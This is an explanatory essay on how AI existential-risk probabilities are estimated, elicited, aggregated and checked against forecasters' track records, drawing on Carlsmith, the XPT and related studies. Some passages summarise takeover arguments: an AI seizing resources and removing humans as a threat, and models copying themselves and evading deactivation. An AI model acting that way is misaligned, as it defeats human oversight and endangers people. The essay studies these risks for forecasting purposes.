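He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Fairly small changes could account for the increase, since raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 60% each would bring the product to 11.6%.

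Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for comments and their own probabilities. Nate Soares put the risk above 77%. He used three premises instead of six, which makes his answer easy to compare with a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
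| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems cause an existential catastrophe once deployed | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's result is about 17 times as high. The date of arrival accounts for a factor of only 1.3, the difficulty of building safe systems for 2.7, and the last premise for almost 5. Soares expected civilisation to respond incompetently, even if it was warned.

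### The objection to multiplying steps

Some critics think a long chain of steps makes the final probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each additional step reduces the product too much. If six steps each deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each step 85% gets 38%.

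It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone estimating premise 5 has to picture a world where testing, regulation and earlier warnings have already failed, and further failures are more likely in that world than they seem from today. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that the premises leave out. Carlsmith accepts this last point, which makes the product of his probabilities a lower bound, and he would have added one or two percentage points for such cases.

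His main reply is that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, and that a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly can easily overlook them. The shorter version also gave him about 5%, which suggests that the number of premises did not determine the result. But this is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, he chose the three figures after getting used to thinking in terms of the six.

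Soares and another reviewer object that Carlsmith divided the wrong outcome into steps. They think that safety, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Suppose that humanity survives only if researchers solve the alignment problem, every leading developer applies the solution, and governments stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. If each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance of survival is 51% and the risk is 49%. A forecaster who is too reluctant to give high probabilities will underestimate whichever outcome they divide into steps. Here that outcome is survival, so they would overstate the risk.

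Carlsmith also restated his premises in positive terms and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But this version doesn't answer the objection. It only negates the original premises, so any one of the positive statements would be enough for safety.

Engineers deal with part of this problem by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of all the known ways in which a system can fail. Steps that must all happen meet at an "and" gate, where the probabilities multiply. Alternative causes meet at an "or" gate. Two independent routes with risks of 5% and 3% give a total of 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9%. A fault tree can omit a route that nobody has thought of, and it is poorly suited to causes that influence one another. Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such influences. Beard and colleagues rate them among the best methods available,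 but in 2020 they knew of no study that had applied one directly to existential risk. Building one requires a probability for every connection, and if there is little evidence, the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting assumptions.

### Why ordinary rewards fail for extinction

Decomposition still leaves someone to supply each number. Elicitation means getting such judgements from people, ideally in a way that encourages them to think hard and answer honestly. For everyday events, organisers can reward accuracy with a Brier score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The expected score, where lower is better, is:

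p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by being honest. But the first term applies only if the event happens, and if the event is human extinction, nobody will be around to calculate it. Only (1 − p)q² remains, and it is lowest when q is zero. A forecaster who wants the best score would therefore report no risk, whatever they believe.

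Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a similar problem. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless, because no winner could spend the money. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 is worth as much as an ordinary bond that pays $1 in that year, since the bond also pays only if somebody is left to cash it. Traders would value the contract and the bond equally whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%, so the contract's price would not reflect their estimate of the risk.

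Metaculus has a question about human extinction by 2100 and asks people to answer it in good faith. Beard and colleagues mention two ways to restore a real incentive for forecasters. One is to trade something that would be useful after a catastrophe, such as a place in a shelter. The other is to bet on related events that people would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon or a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon. Betting on related events would work, but someone would still have to judge how much can be inferred from these events about the risk of extinction.

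### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so that an organiser can reward forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median answer and earns more the closer they come. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because their own careful answer is the best prediction of the other team's.

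This reasoning depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three give the same answer, none gains by changing it, even if the answer is zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and the modelling would lead all three to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

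Karger and colleagues also consider several ways the method could go wrong. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect the others to have. They may also ignore valuable information because they think the other team has missed it. Larger teams reduce this second risk, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Participants could also be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous and have outside judges assess the reasoning.

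They tested the method in June 2021 on questions they could check within four weeks, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The 1,284 people in the final sample had been randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on how close its members' answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median score in standard deviations of the lottery group. Lower scores are better.

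| Basis for prizes | Participants | Accuracy of central forecasts | Accuracy of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two groups with accuracy prizes did not differ significantly in accuracy on their central forecasts. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse when the low and high values participants gave for each outcome were also included. Both groups clearly did better than the lottery group.

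The preprint therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people on short-term questions. Extinction is a much harder test. Anyone could look up the latest oil price in June 2021, which gave people an obvious answer to converge on. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people choose independently because they expect others to choose it. For extinction, the Schelling point could be a familiar number. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, those who say 1% will score well whether or not it is right.

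Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be extremely valuable even if the improvement were small and covered only the next one to five years.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better forecasters in general, or their own opinions may have been close to the average, which may make it easier to guess what others think. In the second case, the result would be weak evidence about whose estimates are right.

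### How the question changes the answer

The same people can give very different estimates depending on how they are asked. When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still matter a great deal. A thousandfold drop, for example, would still turn 5% into 1 in 20,000.

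The odds format may not have caused the lower answers, since the people who answered in odds had also seen examples of very rare events. One reader thought the examples mattered more. Another thought odds alone would lower the answers, because people usually see odds for lotteries and other unlikely events, but see percentages in election forecasts. A follow-up study could separate the two explanations by showing rare events to people who answer in percentages and common events, such as rolling a five on a die, to people who answer in odds. The original experiment shows that the public has no stable number in mind, but it doesn't show which version produces answers closer to the truth.

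Experts' estimates can be unstable too. Paul Christiano estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. According to Aird, Christiano added that he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again. In a 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong gave 33%, 40% and 50% for the chance that humanity does not survive AI, partly because he distinguished AI in general from superintelligent AI.

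An interviewer can sometimes get more considered estimates by making experts examine their assumptions. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts tended to reject the idea outright. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the experts work out what properties it would need. Most then gave useful estimates that agreed reasonably well. One still thought such a disease was impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always be enough. This kind of questioning may also push experts towards the interviewer's opinion.

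Answers to conditional questions can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who estimates Covid-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. The forecaster may believe that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths with one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is severe. Estimates of AI risk with and without strict regulation could mislead in the same way if governments impose it only after a frightening accident. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same.

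### Combining the answers

Once the answers have been collected, someone has to combine them. If five people put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 13.2%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.5%.

The geometric mean of the odds is calculated by first converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0358, and dividing this by 1.0358 converts it back to a probability of about 0.035.

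The geometric mean has to be calculated from odds, not probabilities, for the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe to add up to 100%. For these five people, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 3.0% for catastrophe and 84.2% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 87.2%.

The three rules react differently when one person changes their answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
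|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |

The mean suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the five is right but cannot tell which. It is a poor choice if the highest answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five have looked at roughly the same evidence and made independent errors, each too high or too low by some factor. It also handles new evidence consistently. If they all learn something that should double their odds, the geometric mean doubles too. With the ordinary mean of their probabilities, the result depends on the order of the steps. Updating each person's estimate and then averaging gives 19.3%, but averaging first and then updating gives 23.4%.

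Its weakness is that it is very sensitive to tiny answers, and a single answer of 0% makes the whole result zero. This is a serious problem because the wording of a question can easily make answers several orders of magnitude smaller.

The median would stay at 5% even if the two highest answers rose to 99%, so it is better for reporting typical opinion than for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The choice between median and mean also matters with real data, as Aird records that the Metaculus answers on human extinction by 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8% in July 2019.

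Multiplying medians can also mislead. Suppose three people estimate the chance that superintelligent AI arrives and the chance that, if it does, it causes extinction. The first gives 90% and 2%, the second 50% and 40%, and the third 10% and 10%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 1.8%, 20% and 1%, with a median of 1.8%.

None of the three rules can correct an error that the respondents share. Beard and colleagues warn that researchers often run these surveys at conferences and in small communities where people know each other's views.

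## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

Combining many answers into one number does not resolve the disagreement among them. In the 2022 XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. One possible reason is that the groups had not heard each other's best arguments. The tournament also tested this explanation, because the organisers gave both groups several months to exchange arguments and offered prizes for persuasive ones.

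### What months of argument changed

According to the organisers, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and the experts' estimates stayed far above the superforecasters'.

The organisers looked for the cause in the participants' other forecasts. The two groups often made similar forecasts of what AI would achieve by 2030, which suggests that the experts were not more worried because they expected faster progress. A large gap in risk estimates remained even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. The experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks, which arguments about AI can't explain. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organisers says that people's estimates of different risks were correlated. He suggests that some people may see the world as more fragile than others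 do.

Critics thought the debate was too shallow. Participants had to divide their attention among 59 questions, and discussion dwindled in some teams. One superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks with sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute responded with a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

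The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
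| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell.

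The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Permanent rule by AI over billions of people would not count. This definition may have lowered both groups' estimates, but neither it nor the possibility of survivors in remote places can explain most of the gap, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

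Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of the opposing case closely matched what the other group had written. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding might take longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. In other fields, researchers who work with their opponents often keep their views too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

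### Which events by 2030 would change their minds?

Organisers and participants came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was to happen by 2030, and how high they would put the risk if it did.

The best question for narrowing the gap between worried participants and sceptics was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

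One pair of participants shows how small the effect is. The sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would widen to about 30.3 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it did not. Combining their forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of such a finding, so the expected gap is:

(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) ≈ 21.7 points

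That is about one percentage point less than before. METR will most likely not find these abilities, which would make the worried participant somewhat less worried. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to only 1%.

Low estimates also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because that alone would raise today's estimate above 0.1%. Several developments together might narrow the gap further, but the organisers did not ask about combinations of events.

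Some events would push the groups further apart. The worried group would become more worried if fewer than three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, which is the more likely outcome. If at least three did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Sceptics cared more about superforecasters, and each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

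### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups came much closer to agreement when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
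| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because the median respondent may be a different person in each row.)

The worried group and the sceptics differ less over a thousand years than by 2100, but this does not show that sceptics expect the same catastrophe a few centuries later. The thousand-year question also covered a wider set of harms. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', while for the wider harms by 2100 it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, widening the outcome increased the gap from about 20 to 27. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduced it to about 10, so the longer period does matter.

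The separate forecasts for 2100 suggest that the two groups disagree mainly about extinction. The worried group gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause it, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the worried group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that greatly reduce well-being.

### The spread within each group

People within the same group disagree even more than the group medians do. Among 88 superforecasters in the XPT's published data, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed more closely about 2100, but their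 estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more.

The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so about half of them gave a lower figure, but the median doesn't show whether they gave 0.1% or one in a billion. For many decisions this hardly matters, because both are small. But when answers are this far apart, one person can change an average a lot. If one of the 88 moved from 1% to 50%, the group's mean would rise by 0.56 percentage points, which is more than the median itself. One sceptic in the 2023 study started at one in a billion. In a group of 11, replacing a single answer of 0.1% with one in a billion makes the geometric mean about 3.5 times lower.

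No average works well for two groups this far apart. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither number describes what either group thinks, so reporting both medians and the ranges is more informative.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities for a different reason, because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one known face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and giving both figures shows how much is unknown.

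### Speed, goals and society's response

Different expectations about the speed of change explain part of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, robotics would lag behind and companies would adopt AI slowly. The worried group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought an AI could act in the physical world through people or computer systems.

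The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would pursue. The worried participants argued that an AI with almost any goal could benefit from taking resources and removing humans as a threat. Sceptics replied that only a small share of possible goals would require killing everyone, and that violence and deception have drawbacks for the AI. This dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on when advanced AI would arrive.

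Trust in society's response also matters. The sceptics expected developers to find workable safeguards, and gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the worried group. The median sceptic gave a 10% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require testing of AI systems before deployment, so the sceptics were not relying on early regulation. The median worried participant gave an 80% chance. The worried group may have expected more regulation partly because it expected more alarming events. These were also quick forecasts, made in about ten minutes per question.

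### Different starting assumptions

Sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. One mentioned Y2K, the date fault that many people feared would cripple computers in 2000. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, which it saw as a precedent for what happens to less intelligent species.

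A prior probability is what someone believes before considering a new piece of evidence. Suppose one person's prior for an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and another's is 10%. Both then see a result that they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The result multiplies each person's odds by ten, so the first now gives about 1% and the second about 53%. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between their estimates has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 52.

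*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on. The participants in the 2023 study knew a great deal about each other's estimates, so different priors could plausibly explain why they still disagreed. However, they may also have doubted each other's judgement, and nobody reasons as perfectly as the theorem requires.

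### Self-selection, social pressure and a Harvard audience

People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a survey of that field will find more worry than the arguments alone would produce. The 2023 study cannot measure this effect, because the organisers chose people because they disagreed. Self-selection also doesn't explain why so few people changed their views during the debate.

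Social pressure might explain the disagreement. Both groups would respond most to a change of mind among people like themselves, which could mean that they want to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new information. The study did not distinguish between these two explanations.

A Harvard event in March 2026 offers evidence on both explanations. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

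The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
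|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience's starting estimate was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Some of that difference may come from the wording, since the Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A cleaner comparison comes from a statement also put to Harvard undergraduates in 2024, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with only about 40% of the undergraduates. Opinion may have changed in two years, and few of the audience were undergraduates, but a gap this large suggests strong self-selection. Familiarity with the arguments was not significantly correlated with people's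 estimates before the talk, so the high starting estimate probably reflected who chose to attend more than how much they had read.

The rise afterwards is weaker evidence of persuasion. People answered anonymously, but they had just heard a speaker argue for a high figure and may have felt some pressure to agree. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, with no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Still, the people who knew least changed their estimates most, as one would expect if arguments have the most effect when they are new. The participants in the 2023 study had already encountered most of the arguments, which may partly explain why eight weeks of debate changed their views so little.

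## How accurate have these forecasts been, and can they be trusted?

The forecasters still disagreed widely after months of argument, but their track records might show whom to believe. The XPT's organisers included short-term questions in 2022 partly for this reason, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

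### The first XPT results

Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. But superforecasters and experts made different mistakes. The table shows the probability that each gave to four AI results that later occurred.

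| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

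Something with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise would prove little. But all four results showed faster progress than either group had expected. If the results were independent, the chance of seeing all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. However, one advance in language models can raise all four scores together, so the results count as fewer than four separate surprises. They favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of 65 if they are fully independent, but by only about three if they are all one surprise.

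Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts made larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in the AI examples, where their forecasts were more accurate.

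Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

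The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts no change would give extinction zero probability and still score very well as long as it did not happen. A good score on such questions is therefore poor evidence of skill at judging rare disasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk, but these results don't support the idea that they were better forecasters in general. With only 38 questions, however, the check could have missed a weak relationship.

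More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so if he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025, and most of its long-range forecasts cannot be checked yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Early signs suggest that the panel was too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the fourth wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially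 underestimating progress.

A later survey wave asked superforecasters when AI would outperform them at forecasting. When the results came out in February 2026, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the published summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did (*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). By July, several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares the two (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Parity does not settle when AI will outperform superforecasters, but the change was quick. Only a year earlier, one forecaster had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. AI agents have since taken five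 of the top ten places in an ongoing Metaculus tournament, though he compares such results to exhibition matches (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

Progress was slower than forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score was 72% when people made their forecasts. They expected about 90% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 80%, less than half the expected gain. Some had argued that coding suits reasoning models, and others that companies train their systems specifically for this test. Epoch AI's reviewer still thinks these arguments are broadly right, doubts that faulty questions held the scores down, and finds the outcome slightly puzzling.

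Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, shows a much worse record for the leaders. Of the five forecasts it has settled, only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year.

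These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the website counts a prediction as a failure if its deadline passes, even if the event follows a few months later, while Todd considers how late the event was. The website also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

### From faster progress to the risk of extinction

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have reason to expect transformative AI sooner. But the chance of extinction also depends on what happens after it arrives, which benchmark scores don't measure.

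In the XPT's follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070, compared with the AI experts' 6%. So even if the recent results convinced the superforecasters that AGI was certain by 2070, their estimate could stay at about 1%. The remaining sixfold gap comes from different views about what AGI would do and how well people would control it. Faster progress might make control harder by leaving less time for safety research, but the resolved questions do not test that.

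### How many events would separate 1% from 5%?

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of n unrelated events and another gives each of them 5%. If none of the events happens, that record was more likely on the first forecaster's figures, by a factor of:

(0.99 / 0.95)^n

Each event that does not happen favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.04. The combined factor reaches 20, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, after 73 such events. A single event that does happen favours the second forecaster by a factor of five, which cancels out about 39 that do not.

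A test that allows for such luck needs a larger sample. With 181 events, the first forecaster expects about two to happen and the second about nine. An organiser could side with the second forecaster if at least five happen and with the first otherwise. If one of the two is right, the organiser would choose the wrong one less than 5% of the time.

Human extinction provides only one event for testing forecasters. Suppose one person gave it a 1% chance by 2100, another gave it 5%, and an observer thought them equally likely to be right. Humanity's survival until then would move the observer only from 50–50 to about 51–49 in favor of the lower forecast. The 181 events would therefore have to be other rare events, and somebody would have to judge whether skill at predicting them carries over to extinction.

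### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Past cases are useful for forecasting only if they belong to a suitable reference class, a set of similar events. Car insurers, for example, can use the accidents of comparable drivers. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. Deaths caused by existing AI would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*,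 titotal points out that there are too few of them to establish a trend, and that a trend would describe today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

Forecasts of asteroid risk have a stronger theoretical basis than forecasts of AI risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as the human brain, but this method can't be used to estimate whether people could control it.

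That leaves judgement, which somebody might trust because of the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this changes only one forecast in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better using a logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors heavily, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

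They conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration in practice. This is true of an ordinary track record, but not in general, because an organiser who asked only about rare events would need far fewer forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. The lack of a reference class is the harder problem, because 300 correct forecasts about earthquakes or coups would still be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about AI.

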